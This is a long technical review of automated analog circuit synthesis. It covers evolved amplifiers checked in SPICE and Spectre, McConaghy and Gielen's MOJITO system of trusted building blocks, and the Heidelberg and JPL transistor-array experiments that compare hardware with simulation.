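| Connection points, excluding ground | At most 14 |
| Steady input current | At most 100 nA |
| Current from each supply | At most 4 mA |
| Bandwidth | 500 kHz |
| Distortion, component count, transistor area | As low as possible |

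The search failed in 77 runs and produced an amplifier in the 78th, after 20,385 generations. Koza's 11 runs on patented functions had all succeeded without current limits. The limits may partly explain the difference, but the two projects also differed in algorithm, population size and target circuits.

That first amplifier ran on ±5 volts and had a gain of only 35 decibels. It also contained an 87.1-nanofarad capacitor in a part of the circuit that Gomes calls rather useless. At a typical 1 femtofarad per square micrometer, this capacitor would cover 87 square millimeters, the area of a large chip. The area term in the score counted only transistors, so it did not penalize the capacitor's size.

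The designers then started further runs from this circuit and lowered the supply voltages in small steps to ±0.8 volts. Along the way, they replaced the simple transistor model with BSIM3, a much more detailed one, and set its parameters close to those of a 130-nanometer process. The final circuit no longer has any capacitors. It has five transistors, with W/L ratios of 5, 7, 21, 33 and 200, and a total transistor area of 66.5 square micrometers.

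### The power implied by the published figures

Campilho-Gomes and colleagues simulated the five-transistor amplifier again in Spectre, a commercial simulator, with models for a standard 130-nanometer process and a load of 10 picofarads. The gain was 102 and the bandwidth 684 kHz, which gives a gain-bandwidth product of 70 MHz. They also calculated a figure of merit, which is the gain-bandwidth product times the load capacitance, divided by the power. The result was 1,436 MHz·pF/mW. The implied power is therefore

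P = 70 MHz × 10 pF / 1,436 = 0.49 mW

This doesn't agree with the supply current in the same results. Gomes gives 243.6 microamperes from each of the two 0.8-volt supplies, for a total power of 0.39 milliwatts. The figure of merit should then be about 1,795. The published value is almost exactly what two 1-volt supplies would give, so the designers may have calculated it with the wrong voltage, which would make their amplifier look worse than it is.

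The speed is physically plausible for such a small current. A single-stage amplifier driving a 10-picofarad load needs a transistor with a transconductance of 4.4 milliamperes per volt to reach 70 MHz. Dividing this by the whole supply current gives 18 per volt, well below the ceiling of about 28. With more than one stage of gain, the output transistor would need less transconductance. The result therefore doesn't depend on the unlimited transconductance of the Level 1 model.

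### What the check in Spectre can reveal

Spectre is a separate program from ngspice, so a gain caused by an error in ngspice's solver would probably have disappeared. The Spectre simulation also replaced approximate transistor parameters with those of an actual process. A circuit that worked only at one exact threshold voltage might have failed, but this one kept a gain of 102 against a target of 100. This is stronger evidence against a simulator artifact than Koza's repeat simulations in MicroSim.

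Like the earlier simulations, these two use ideal supplies and do not enforce voltage limits. Both also omit wire resistance and capacitance unless the designer adds them. Many 130-nanometer processes rate their standard transistors for about 1.2 volts, while this amplifier has 1.6 volts between its supplies. Transistors with thicker gate insulation can withstand more, but the published description omits which type the designers used. Listing the voltages across the five transistors would show whether any exceeds its limit.

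The offset is a clearer weakness. The schematic shows currents of 1.5 and 6.5 microamperes in the two 200-kilohm load resistors, which puts the output at 0.50 volts with no input, only 0.3 volts below the positive supply. The Spectre results include an input offset of −6 millivolts, which presumably brings the output back near the center. With that offset and an output amplitude of about 0.1 volts, distortion was 0.67%.

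### Corners, random variation, layout and silicon

Campilho-Gomes and colleagues did not test random variation or layout parasitics, citing computing time. Random variation is usually tested with a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a simulation many times with slightly different transistors. They also left corners out of the search for the amplifier with a gain of 40, reported the 130-nanometer amplifier under only one set of conditions, and did not report a fabricated chip. Sripramong and Toumazou's abstract does not mention random variation, parasitics, corners or a fabricated chip. An abstract would probably mention a working chip but could easily omit the other three.

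Random variation is probably the most serious omission for the 130-nanometer amplifier. Two neighboring transistors the size of its smallest one typically differ in threshold voltage by about 3 millivolts. A shift equivalent to 3 millivolts at the input moves the output by 0.3 volts, enough to push it from 0.50 volts to the positive supply. Corners can shift thresholds by tens of millivolts, though part of the effect may cancel between transistors. Layout parasitics are less of a concern at the output, where an extra 0.1 picofarads of wiring capacitance would lower the bandwidth by about 1%.

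Engineers usually handle threshold shifts with a differential pair, in which a shift common to both transistors largely cancels. Campilho-Gomes and colleagues instead evolved single-input amplifiers to reduce simulation time, arguing that engineers routinely analyze only half of a differential circuit. Half-circuit analysis is reasonable for calculating gain, but it relies on the whole circuit already having a stable operating point, and a single-input amplifier lacks the symmetry that helps provide one.

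Computing time justifies leaving Monte Carlo analysis out of the search, but not skipping it for the final circuit. Simulating one amplifier a thousand times takes about as many simulations as four generations of 240 circuits.

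## Op-amps assembled only from trusted building blocks

The random variation that the Lisbon group left out of its tests was central to an industrial critique of evolved circuits. In *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* (2005), Trent McConaghy and Georges Gielen asked why no company used genetic programming to design topologies, even though Koza's group had matched patented circuits with it. McConaghy had suggested the LM124 problem to Koza's group and had co-founded a circuit-design software company that Synopsys bought in 2004. At the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven in Belgium, he, Gielen and their colleagues built MOJITO, which assembles operational amplifiers only from sub-circuits that experts already trust. Solido Design Automation, which McConaghy also co-founded, holds a patent on the system.

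### "SPICE can lie"

A faulty chip is harder to fix than a faulty circuit board, which an engineer can often repair with a soldering iron. If a finished chip fails, the company has to redesign it, pay for a new set of masks (the patterns that define its layers) and reach the market late. The masks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. McConaghy and Gielen argue that a topology nobody has built before makes such a failure much more likely.

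They write that "SPICE can lie" because of its device models, convergence problems (covered in the previous sections) and perhaps inadequate models of parasitics. One device-model fault they mention is transistor equations that don't pass smoothly from one operating region to another. Human designers know where the models are poor and keep their transistors out of those regions, but nothing leads an evolutionary search to avoid them.

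Trusted topologies also protect against manufacturing variation, which an ordinary simulation doesn't reward. Component values vary by 10–20% between chips and production runs, but neighboring parts on the same chip differ by only 1–2%. Engineers therefore make performance depend on ratios of component values. If an amplifier stage has a resistor as its load, its gain changes by 10–20% with the resistor. If the load is a transistor matched to the amplifying one, the two vary together and the gain stays nearly constant. Both versions can score the same in SPICE with nominal values, so a search that doesn't simulate manufacturing variation won't favor the matched transistor.

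### Long, narrow transistors

McConaghy and Gielen call a design a "cheat" when its measured performance is good but inspection shows it is useless, for instance because nobody could build it. Their example is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors.

They don't explain why such transistors score well, but the Level 1 formula from the previous section suggests a reason. For example, an n-channel transistor 1 micrometer wide and 100 micrometers long, with K = 20.7 µA/V² and an overdrive of 1 volt, carries 0.1 microamperes in saturation and behaves like a resistor of about 4.8 megohms at low drain voltages. Large load resistances and tiny currents give high gain at almost no power. In hardware, an error of 0.1 micrometers in the width would change the current by about 10%, and the long channel would make the transistor slow. The simulated values are also less reliable, because model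 parameters usually come from measurements on transistors with more ordinary proportions.

Limiting the ratio of width to length fixes the problem, but somebody first has to notice it, add the limit and repeat the run. The next run may exploit something else.

Sizing a known circuit leaves less room for simulator artifacts. The search can't add transistors, so a long, narrow one can appear only where the designer placed a transistor. The designer also chose each transistor for a job and knows which operating region it needs. In a differential pair, for example, one transistor supplies the current that the other two share, and a sizing tool can require it to stay in saturation. A transistor added by genetic programming has no assigned job, so there is no such requirement to check.

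McConaghy and Gielen base this diagnosis on their industrial experience and give no count of how often cheats occurred. They also say genetic programming has an advantage over sizing tools because it often scores whole waveforms instead of a few summary numbers.

### How 100 million designs become 152 years

The obvious way to prevent cheats is to test every candidate as thoroughly as an engineer would test a finished design. McConaghy and Gielen estimated how long that would take. They assumed 100 million candidates, which they considered typical for a challenging problem. Each candidate needs simulating at eight corners for temperature, supply voltage and load, with ten random samples of manufacturing variation at each corner. One simulation of all the test fixtures takes a minute on a 1 GHz computer, and including the layout parasitics makes it ten times longer. With 1,000 computers working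 in parallel, the time is

10⁸ × 8 × 10 × 1 min × 10 / 1,000 = 8 × 10⁷ min ≈ 152 years

Because the factors multiply, the effect of changing any one of them is easy to calculate:

| Assumption changed | Length of run |
|---|---|
| None | 152 years |
| No layout allowance | 15 years |
| No corners, random samples or layout | 69 days |
| 0.25 seconds per simulation | 7.6 months |
| 30 computers | About 5,070 years |
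| Robustness checks only for the best 1% of candidates | 1.7 years |

The robustness checks multiply the computing time by 800. The minute per simulation matters nearly as much, since Koza's group needed only 0.25 seconds per circuit in 1997, though for much simpler tests. Assuming 1,000 computers is generous for a chip company, since industrial clusters for automated sizing typically had 5 to 30 processors, according to *Trustworthy Topology Synthesis* (2009).

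The least realistic assumption is that every candidate gets every check. A circuit with no gain at room temperature does not need 80 more simulations. If each candidate got one ordinary simulation and only the best 1% got the full set, the run would take less than two years. The estimate is therefore a good argument against brute force, as McConaghy and Gielen present it, but not a lower limit for genetic programming in general. They thought better algorithms might eventually make the problem manageable.

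Some of their other assumptions are too favorable. They call ten random samples optimistic, and a simple calculation supports them. A circuit that would fail in one of every five manufactured copies still has an 11% chance of passing all ten samples, so among millions of candidates, many would pass by luck. Harder problems could also need simulations that take 6 to 600 times as long and 10 to 100 times as many candidates, which would extend the run to 9,000 to 9 million years.

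Koza's group had expected faster computers to make genetic programming steadily more powerful. McConaghy and Gielen reply that analog synthesis is "Anti-Mooreware", because each new generation of chips also needs more detailed simulation. For example, modeling the electrical noise that travels through the silicon took 30 minutes on four processors, or 120 minutes of processor time, compared with one minute in their estimate. This argument applies to designers who always move to the newest process. Many analog chips use older processes, whose models don't become more demanding, so faster computers help there.

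### A grammar of op-amps

MOJITO avoids most of the work of guarding against simulator artifacts by building op-amps only from trusted blocks. *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2007) introduced it with a space of 3,528 one-stage and two-stage op-amps. Koza's group had also given its 2004 search some known transistor groups, but that search could ignore them and connect single transistors freely.

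*Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction*, a patent by McConaghy (2013), gives the fullest description of this approach. Its library has about 30 blocks of three types. An atomic block is a single part, such as a transistor, resistor or capacitor. A compound block joins several smaller blocks in a fixed way. A flexible block offers a choice between alternatives, such as three kinds of current mirror.

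The blocks form a grammar, a set of rules for expanding a general description into a specific one, much as a sentence expands into a subject and a verb. To produce a standard two-stage amplifier, the system starts with "op-amp" and chooses two stages over one. The two-stage op-amp expands into a differential input stage, an output stage and a capacitor between them. The input stage expands into an input pair and a load, the load into a simple current mirror, and the mirror into two transistors. The process ends when only atomic blocks remain.

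The number of topologies can be calculated from the grammar by adding the counts of alternatives and multiplying the counts of parts that are combined. For example, a stage with three possible inputs, three loads and two level shifters has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions. If an op-amp is either this stage alone or this stage followed by one of ten output stages, there are 18 + (18 × 10) = 198 possible op-amps. Earlier systems that selected among trusted op-amps offered 24 and 64 topologies.

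The system arranges the transistors in a stage according to two yes-or-no parameters, which set whether the input transistors are p-channel and whether the load connects to the positive supply. If both are yes or both are no, the current has to turn back toward the supply it came from, so the system inserts a "folded" version of the stage. Otherwise it stacks the transistors in a straight line. The search can thus change one parameter and get a very different netlist that is still a sensible amplifier.

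MOJITO also sizes transistors in an unusual order, choosing their currents, voltages and lengths first and then finding the widths that produce them. For this, McConaghy simulated 350,000 combinations in advance for each of the two transistor types and stored the results in a table. Because each block has a known purpose, the program can check before running SPICE that the block's transistors are in the right operating region, a requirement that free topology search lacks.

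The checks remove many bad sizings with little computation. A new random topology typically went through 1,000 to 3,000 sizings before it passed the checks that need no simulation. It then needed another 100 to 300 to pass similar checks in SPICE, and 300 to 1,000 more to reach minimum performance. The procedure usually took less than ten minutes on one computer. Without this procedure, complicated amplifiers died out within a few generations because they performed much worse than simple ones when given random sizes.

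### Several objectives instead of one score

Koza scored amplifiers by combining gain, offset and other quantities into one number, so a badly chosen weight could make a requirement meaningless. MOJITO keeps the objectives separate and returns a set of Pareto-optimal designs. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other design found is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An engineer then chooses from the set, for instance by accepting higher power consumption in exchange for more speed.

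With five objectives, nearly every design is better than the others at something. A standard method for thinning the set keeps the designs that differ most from one another, but these are often excellent on one or two objectives and terrible on the rest. McConaghy's system instead ranks the designs on each objective and prefers those with the best average rank. It also groups circuits by age, counted in generations since their oldest ancestor entered the population, and periodically adds new random circuits. A young topology competes mainly with other young ones until the search has had time to size it properly.

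In the experiments, MOJITO used HSPICE, a commercial version of SPICE, with a 0.18-micrometer process and a 1.8-volt supply. Every op-amp had to have a gain of at least 30 decibels, a gain-bandwidth product of at least 1 GHz and a phase margin above 65 degrees. It also had to use no more than 100 milliwatts and satisfy dozens of limits on the operating regions of its transistors. The power limit was loose, since it allowed 56 milliamperes at 1.8 volts, but power was also an objective, so selection still favored lower currents.

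McConaghy first tried cases with a known answer. Only n-channel input transistors can work when the amplifier's inputs rest at 1.5 volts, and only p-channel ones can work at 0.3 volts. MOJITO selected the correct type in both cases. In a larger experiment, it searched for designs with high gain, speed, slew rate and dynamic range, and low power. After 12 hours on 30 processor cores, it returned 1,576 Pareto-optimal designs, which used only 15 of the 3,528 topologies. McConaghy found this reassuring because many analog designers believe that a couple of dozen op-amp topologies serve most purposes.

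McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2011), in *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies*, describe MOJITO as orders of magnitude faster than open-ended systems. The published figures support this if the same kinds of work are counted for both. The larger MOJITO experiment used 360 core-hours. The 152-year estimate comes to 152,000 computer-years, but it includes corners, random samples and layout, which the MOJITO run did not. Without them, the estimate is 190 computer-years, about 4,600 times the MOJITO run, mostly because MOJITO simulated 180,000 candidates instead of 100 million.

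Palmers, McConaghy and colleagues (2009) later enlarged the library to about 100,000 topologies by adding symmetrical amplifiers and other blocks. A run with six objectives returned 17,438 designs with 152 topologies. Of these, 59 outperformed an expert's reference circuit. That is only 0.3%, but most of the designs are deliberate compromises between objectives, and an engineer needs only one good design. The 59 designs had 12 topologies, so the result does not depend on a single structure.

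### Manufacturing variation in MOJITO-R

According to *Variation-Aware Topology Synthesis and Knowledge Extraction* (2009), the original MOJITO simulated each op-amp under nominal conditions. Its successor, MOJITO-R, includes manufacturing variation to steer the search toward robust topologies.

The tool represents variation by process corners and searches at several levels of difficulty at the same time, a method that *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* (2009) calls "structural homotopy". Harder levels test each design at more process corners. Easier levels need fewer simulations, so the search can explore many topologies there and reserve the more demanding tests for more promising ones. This addresses the main weakness of the brute-force estimate, in which even hopeless candidates receive every check.

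The objectives include power, area, performance and yield, which is the share of manufactured circuits that meet their specifications. In a validation run, MOJITO-R returned 78,643 Pareto-optimal designs with 982 topologies, or about 80 per topology.

These designs cover various combinations of specifications and yield, and a circuit that often fails in production can still be Pareto-optimal if it is exceptionally fast or small. An engineer can see how much each improvement reduces yield, whereas in a nominal simulation the same fast circuit would simply look best.

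How far the yield figures can be trusted depends on the choice of corners. McConaghy and Gielen warned in 2005 that the usual "fast" and "slow" transistor corners don't bracket the extremes of analog performance. They considered a more physical model quite accurate, but it adds eight random variables per transistor, so a medium-sized circuit can have hundreds.

The patent's op-amp results all come from simulation. The abstracts of the papers on MOJITO, its extension and MOJITO-R do not mention a fabricated chip, although McConaghy and Gielen had written that genetic programming would ultimately need to demonstrate working chips. Many of the individual blocks have worked in other people's chips, which is considerable evidence for the topologies but not for the sizes MOJITO produced.

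### What trust by construction covers

The Leuven group describes its topologies as "trustworthy by construction" because every circuit the grammar can produce consists of approved blocks in approved arrangements. This restriction guards against some simulator artifacts better than others.

Restricting the search to trusted blocks is most useful against behavior that the score leaves out. MOJITO's objectives and listed performance constraints did not include noise, input offset or power supply rejection. A search with free topologies could therefore have produced circuits that did badly on all three without lowering their scores. The blocks in MOJITO's library come from textbooks, and engineers have already measured how such blocks perform on all three. A differential pair with a current mirror suppresses disturbances common to both inputs, whether or not this counts toward the score. Familiar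 blocks also make solver errors less likely, since engineers have simulated and built them many times.

The grammar does not guarantee sensible sizes. To show how MOJITO encodes a circuit, McConaghy's patent lists the values for a two-stage amplifier with a textbook topology. The transistor that supplies the input stage is 39.6 micrometers long, 220 times the process's minimum of 0.18 micrometers, and the stage's current is 16 milliamperes. A transistor that long would have to be at least several millimeters wide to carry this current. The patent does not present the circuit as a winning design, and a 1 GHz speed requirement should eliminate it. But the score rules out such a transistor, not the grammar, so a run that did not measure speed or area could still give a trusted topology useless sizes.

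Trusted blocks can also fail in combination. Two sound amplifier stages can oscillate when connected with feedback, so MOJITO still has to check the phase margin. Blocks can become outdated too. McConaghy and Gielen point out that supply voltages fall faster than transistor thresholds from one process generation to the next. Eventually there is too little voltage for a cascode, a common arrangement of two stacked transistors. An expert then has to revise the library, or the search will spend its time on blocks that no longer work.

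Using only trusted building blocks greatly limits novelty. An op-amp library can't produce a cube-root circuit or a better op-amp that depends on an unknown arrangement of transistors. This matters little to a company that needs a reliable amplifier soon, because most of the work is choosing and sizing a known topology. But MOJITO offers almost no evidence on whether a search can invent circuits with little human help, which was the question Koza's group asked, because the inventive part is already in the library.

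### Adding new structures and tracking them

The Leuven group also tried to recover some novelty. In *Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs*, McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2007) add new structures "in a trackable fashion" and treat trustworthiness as something to trade against performance. The system starts with trusted designs. According to the patent, it copies a sized circuit, randomly alters one of its blocks, and keeps the new version only if it meets the criteria.

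The system rewards a novel circuit only if the novelty improves performance. Suppose a trusted op-amp has a gain of 60 decibels and uses 2 milliwatts. If an altered version has the same figures, the trusted one is preferable. If the altered version has a gain of 70 decibels, it stays in the set, and the engineer can see which block changed and decide whether the extra 10 decibels justify the risk. One unfamiliar block is far easier to check than an evolved circuit with 25 unfamiliar transistors.

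McConaghy's patent compares the approaches as follows, where "trustworthy" means that designers trust a result by construction or can easily identify what is new in it.

| Approach | New functions | New structures | Trustworthy | Wide choice of topologies | Reasonable computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koza's group; Lohn and Colombano | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sripramong and Toumazou, and similar work | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Borderline |
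| Early selection among known op-amps | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| MOJITO | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MOJITO with tracked novelty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are an inventor's ratings of his own system and its competitors, and the last row is the most doubtful. Tracking shows an engineer where the risk is but doesn't reduce it. A random change can exploit a fault in a transistor model, as it could in Koza's runs, and the false improvement would keep the altered circuit in the set. A sensible user would simulate the changed block again with other models and under more conditions before believing the gain.

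The group later assessed its work more modestly than the table suggests. *Novel Variation-Aware Topology Synthesis* (2009) calls its methods "tentative first steps". It also says that, because of fabrication costs, a new topology is justified only if no known circuit will do, the possible gain is orders of magnitude, or the idea can be tried without risk.

### Op-amp generators in 2026

Recent generators mostly use language models, and several drop the library of trusted blocks to allow a wider range of circuits. Their rules cover whether a circuit is valid, not whether engineers have reason to trust it.

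*AnalogToBi* (2026) uses a grammar to help a model connect individual devices in electrically valid ways, whereas MOJITO's grammar contains proven sub-circuits. Its stated aim is to generate valid circuits without evaluating how they operate. A separate case study simulated some of the topologies, including an op-amp, in SPICE with default sizes. Default sizes make it harder for a search to mask a poor topology with extreme component values, but they can also make a good topology look bad.

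*AaLLM* (2026) covers both topology and sizing. It tests its topology generator on 24 op-amp specifications with 50 samples each, and all 1,200 circuits counted as valid. A circuit was valid if its SPICE simulation converged and its gain was positive in decibels, meaning its output was larger than its input. A circuit with a gain of 1.01 would pass, as would one with an enormous supply current or a row of long, narrow transistors. The perfect result therefore measures only how reliably the model generates circuits that amplify. Any further performance has to come from the sizing stage. *AaLLM* presents some of the resulting op-amps as novel topologies.

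Li, Li and colleagues argue in *Compensation-Aware Topology Synthesis of Multistage Op-Amp* that building directly from transistors introduces too much structural detail, while a very abstract description can hide important transistor behavior. They look for a level of description between the two. Their tool, AnalogSyn, works in two steps and concentrates on compensation, the added components that keep a multistage amplifier from oscillating. Compensation is a good place to allow variety because there are many ways to arrange it and a simulation can directly measure its main effect, the phase margin.

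A generator that doesn't build from a trusted library could still track novelty as MOJITO does. A program could compare each generated netlist with a library of known blocks and mark the transistors that belong to none of them, so an engineer would know where to look first.

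## Circuits evolved on real transistors and compared with simulation

All the searches described so far scored their circuits in simulation. Groups at Heidelberg University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) also measured candidates on a field-programmable transistor array, a chip whose transistors a computer can reconnect by opening and closing electronic switches. To test a candidate, the computer sets the switches, applies input voltages and records the output. Measuring on the chip rules out high scores caused by a faulty transistor model or solver, but a high score can still be an artifact of the switches, the test or the individual chip.

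### The Heidelberg transistor array

The physicist Martin Trefzer worked with a transistor array that his colleague Jörg Langeheine had designed. *Evolution of Transistor Circuits* (Trefzer, 2006) describes the chip as a 16-by-16 grid of 256 cells, with n-channel and p-channel cells alternating in a checkerboard pattern. Each cell behaves like one MOSFET with an adjustable size. It contains 20 real transistors, and switching on different ones gives a width of 1 to 15 micrometers and a length of 0.6 to 8 micrometers. Other switches connect the transistor's terminals to the neighboring cells, the 5-volt supply or ground. The layout makes short circuits impossible, so no candidate circuit can destroy the chip.

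Testing a logic gate takes two passes of 640 input voltages each, about 1.4 milliseconds in total, not counting the time to load the settings. At that rate, the 500,000 candidates of one run need 12 minutes of measurement. Simulating them would take 35 hours at the 0.25 seconds that Koza's group needed per SPICE evaluation.

The disadvantage is that the switches become part of every circuit. A closed switch adds about 330 ohms at a transistor's source or drain, and the path to the transistor's gate has a resistance of about 2,310 ohms. A current of 0.1 milliamperes causes a 33-millivolt drop across each source or drain switch. The switches also add capacitance. Separately, the measuring system is accurate only to about 20 millivolts.

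Trefzer defined three kinds of netlist to compare the chip with SPICE. The first contains only the transistors that the circuit uses. The second adds the average resistance of the closed switches. The third includes every transistor in the switches themselves, but simulating a large circuit this way could take up to a day, so he made most comparisons with the second kind.

### Logic gates and comparators

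Trefzer evolved six types of logic gate and a comparator, whose output is 5 volts or 0 depending on which of its two inputs is higher. He ran two genetic algorithms 50 times on each task. One could leave a transistor terminal connected to nothing but open switches. On the chip, the switch circuitry still affects such a terminal, but in a simple netlist the terminal floats. The other algorithm, the Turtle GA, keeps adding or removing connections until no terminal is left dangling, so its circuits have a chance of working elsewhere.

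The two algorithms did about equally well on the gates. For comparators, about half the runs of the unrestricted algorithm reached a root-mean-square error below 0.7 volts, compared with a quarter of the Turtle GA's runs. Avoiding dangling terminals therefore made good comparators somewhat harder to evolve on the chip. The results below are for the Turtle GA.

| Circuit | Runs with an error below 0.7 V on the chip | Best circuit of each run in SPICE |
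|---|---|---|
| NAND, NOR | Almost all of 50 | About 50–70% of all gates failed |
| AND, OR | About two-thirds | As above |
| XOR, XNOR | At least 2 of 50 | As above |
| Comparator | About a quarter | About half failed with constant inputs, three-quarters with changing ones |

At least one gate of each type worked as well in a simulation with constant inputs as on the chip, and at least four comparators performed similarly in all three tests.

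The failure rates overstate the gap between chip and simulation for the XOR and XNOR gates, most of which already worked badly on the chip. The NAND and NOR gates are better evidence, because nearly all of them worked in hardware and a large share still failed in SPICE. Trefzer attributes the gates' additional failures with changing inputs to capacitances missing from the netlist, but some circuits may also have been too slow for the simulated test. His simulated waveforms last only 350 to 500 nanoseconds, while the chip allowed each circuit more than a microsecond to respond to a single voltage.

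He suggests that the circuits failed mainly because they tended to connect their inputs to each other. In the best NAND gate, for example, two transistors that are always on mix the two input voltages. The mixed voltage controls how strongly other transistors pull an internal node up or down, and an inverter converts that node's voltage to a clean 0 or 1. This works on the array because strong amplifiers drive the inputs. In a larger circuit, the preceding gate would have to supply the current that flows between the inputs, and its output voltage could shift.

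One evolved circuit worked as a rough comparator on the chip and in SPICE when the netlist included switch resistance. Without that resistance, it was only an inverter. The mismatch therefore came from the missing resistance, not from the transistor model or the solver. A builder could in principle preserve the function by adding resistors of the same values, though few engineers would want a comparator that depended on them.

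The best NAND, AND and OR gates also worked in a simulation with plain transistors and no switches, but the NOR, XOR and XNOR gates and the comparators that Trefzer examined did not.

### Moving a circuit to another chip

Hardware evolution had a reputation for producing circuits that worked on only one chip. Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using a 10-by-10 corner of a commercial chip intended for digital logic. According to Trefzer, some parts of the circuit were essential even though they had no connection to the rest. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) point out in *Mixtrinsic Evolution* that the circuit also behaved differently on another part of the same chip.

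In *GPIC*, Terry, Marcus and colleagues expected similar trouble with transistor arrays. These arrays don't force a search to keep transistors in their normal operating range, and the team thought circuits with transistors outside that range would probably be unreliable at different temperatures and on different chips.

Trefzer measured the best circuit of every run on three copies of the Heidelberg array. The logic gates worked equally well on all three. The comparators' error rose by about 150 to 250 millivolts on chips other than the one they had evolved on, probably because a comparator has to switch at an exact voltage. He concluded that the search had not exploited differences between individual chips.

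This is good evidence against the problem that Thompson's circuit had, at least for gates. But the three chips have the same switches in the same places, so a circuit that needs 2,310 ohms in front of a gate will have that resistance on every chip. In the thesis, Trefzer counts both the simulator and the other arrays as "other technologies", and he did not turn the evolved circuits into layouts for a separate chip.

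### Oscillators and operational amplifiers

Oscillators transferred worst. Only 6 of 100 runs produced any, with frequencies from 57 to 450 kHz, and none of these worked in simulation.

The SPICE simulations may have been wrong in some of these cases. An oscillator's frequency depends on capacitance, and the netlists that include switch resistance omit switch capacitance. The simulations may also have stayed at an unstable operating point, as can happen when a simulation includes no noise. Simulating the oscillators with the full switch circuitry and a small initial disturbance would test both explanations.

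Because of what he had learned about mixed inputs, Trefzer fixed the two inputs of the operational amplifiers to the gates of identical transistors. The search designed the rest of each circuit in a 9-by-9 area of the array. It treated 12 quantities as separate objectives, including offset, settling time, distortion and the number of transistors. For comparison, he built textbook amplifiers on the same array, where the same switches affected them.

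The table shows how many of the 50 runs in each series produced an amplifier that matched the textbook design, or came within 10% of it, on a given number of objectives. For each run, Trefzer simulated the amplifier that had matched the most objectives on the chip.

| Test | Input transistors | At least 1 objective | At least 3 | At least 6 | At least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip | n-channel | 50 | 48 | 32 | 1 |
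| On the chip | p-channel | 50 | 46 | 14 | 1 |
| SPICE with switch resistance | n-channel | 23 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| SPICE with switch resistance | p-channel | 23 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| SPICE with plain transistors | n-channel | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| SPICE with plain transistors | p-channel | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

With plain transistors, 43 of the 50 amplifiers in each series no longer matched the textbook design on any objective. A few still matched it on six, which Trefzer considers promising because a circuit of plain transistors is much easier to understand and reuse.

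However, a circuit can match six objectives without being a good amplifier. Between 59% and 69% of all the evolved circuits had lower distortion than the textbook design, but only 2% to 4% were better at preserving the signal's size. Trefzer attributes this to many candidates passing the input more or less directly to the output. This satisfied the tests that required the two to be equal, much as a plain wire did well on parts of Koza's amplifier score.

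The array also could not measure gain directly, because it has no fixed resistors and no feedback path without losses. The closest substitute was a test of whether the output swings fully to 0 or 5 volts as one input passes the other. With 100 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 5 volts, neighboring points are about 50 millivolts apart. An output that jumps the full 5 volts between neighboring points has a gain of at least 100, but the test cannot distinguish 100 from 100,000. Replacing simulation with hardware therefore removed model errors but also a useful test, since SPICE can easily measure this difference.

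### Scoring in simulation and hardware together

The JPL group built its first transistor array partly to check simulations. Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues explain in *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture* that they could load a circuit evolved on a simulated array directly onto the real chip. When they tried this, some circuits failed.

The clearest experiment, in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, tried to evolve an AND gate from a single cell of eight transistors and 24 switches. The switches allow about 16.8 million settings, of which a run of 30 circuits over 30 generations could test at most 900. The group did about 20 runs only in simulation and about 20 only on the chip. Of two top circuits from simulation, one worked on the chip, but the one with the higher score did not. A circuit evolved on the chip worked there but gave the wrong output in SPICE. Stoica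 and colleagues give no failure rate for the remaining runs, so the experiment shows that circuits evolved in either setting can fail in the other, but not how often they do.

A circuit can behave differently in simulation and on real transistors for several reasons. The SPICE model may be simplified, or the initial charge on a node may be unknown. Measuring equipment loads the circuit, and a chip's behavior changes with temperature. Charge left by one candidate can also affect the next, so a circuit may do well in a rapid series of tests but fail when measured alone.

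Their remedy, mixtrinsic evolution, uses both kinds of test in one search. The "combined" version tests every candidate both in SPICE and on the chip, and averages the two results to get its fitness. The "complementary" version gives each candidate only one of the two tests, chosen at random with equal probability. A circuit that works only in SPICE can score well in one generation, but its descendants will probably soon be tested on the chip. The chance that a single line of descent avoids the chip for ten generations is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

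The complementary version needs about half as many simulations. The combined version tests each circuit more thoroughly, but averaging the two scores can hide a poor result on one test. If higher scores are better, a circuit that scores 1.0 in SPICE and 0.6 on the chip averages 0.8 and beats one that scores 0.75 on both. Using the lower of the two scores would prevent this.

The group ran each version five times. In every experiment, the six best circuits of the last generation behaved similarly in SPICE and on the chip. These are small runs on one easy gate, but the method addresses the cause of the artifacts, because a circuit can no longer be selected for a property that only the model or only the chip has.

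In preliminary experiments, the group also reversed the aim by rewarding circuits that worked well on the chip and badly in SPICE, and the search found some. Selection can therefore widen the gap between chip and simulation as well as close it, depending on how circuits are scored.

### Gates that worked only as tested

A useless circuit can also pass both in SPICE and on the chip if both evaluations use the same inadequate test. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues in the JPL group, describes several logic gates with this problem.

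One evolved NAND gate gave the right outputs when its inputs changed every few microseconds and wrong ones when they changed over seconds. The group had evolved several such gates, which work only if the inputs switch before stored charge drains away. For example, if a node with a capacitance of 50 femtofarads leaks 1 picoampere, its voltage changes by 20 volts per second, or 0.2 millivolts in 10 microseconds and 3 volts in 0.15 seconds. The published failure comes from a SPICE simulation, not a measurement on a chip. SPICE had computed the fast response correctly, and a longer simulation revealed the fault. Testing only with slow inputs produces slow gates, so the group recommends a long simulation with steps short enough to measure speed.

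The order of the inputs also matters. Stoica and colleagues evolved an OR gate on the four input combinations in one fixed order, in which the output rose once and never had to fall. When they later tested other sequences, the output fell very slowly. An OR gate outputs 0 for the input 00 and 1 for the other three combinations, so its output can change in six ways, from 00 to each of the other three and back. A sequence of seven inputs that returns to 00 after each of the others covers all six changes, and the group used seven inputs in its later tests.

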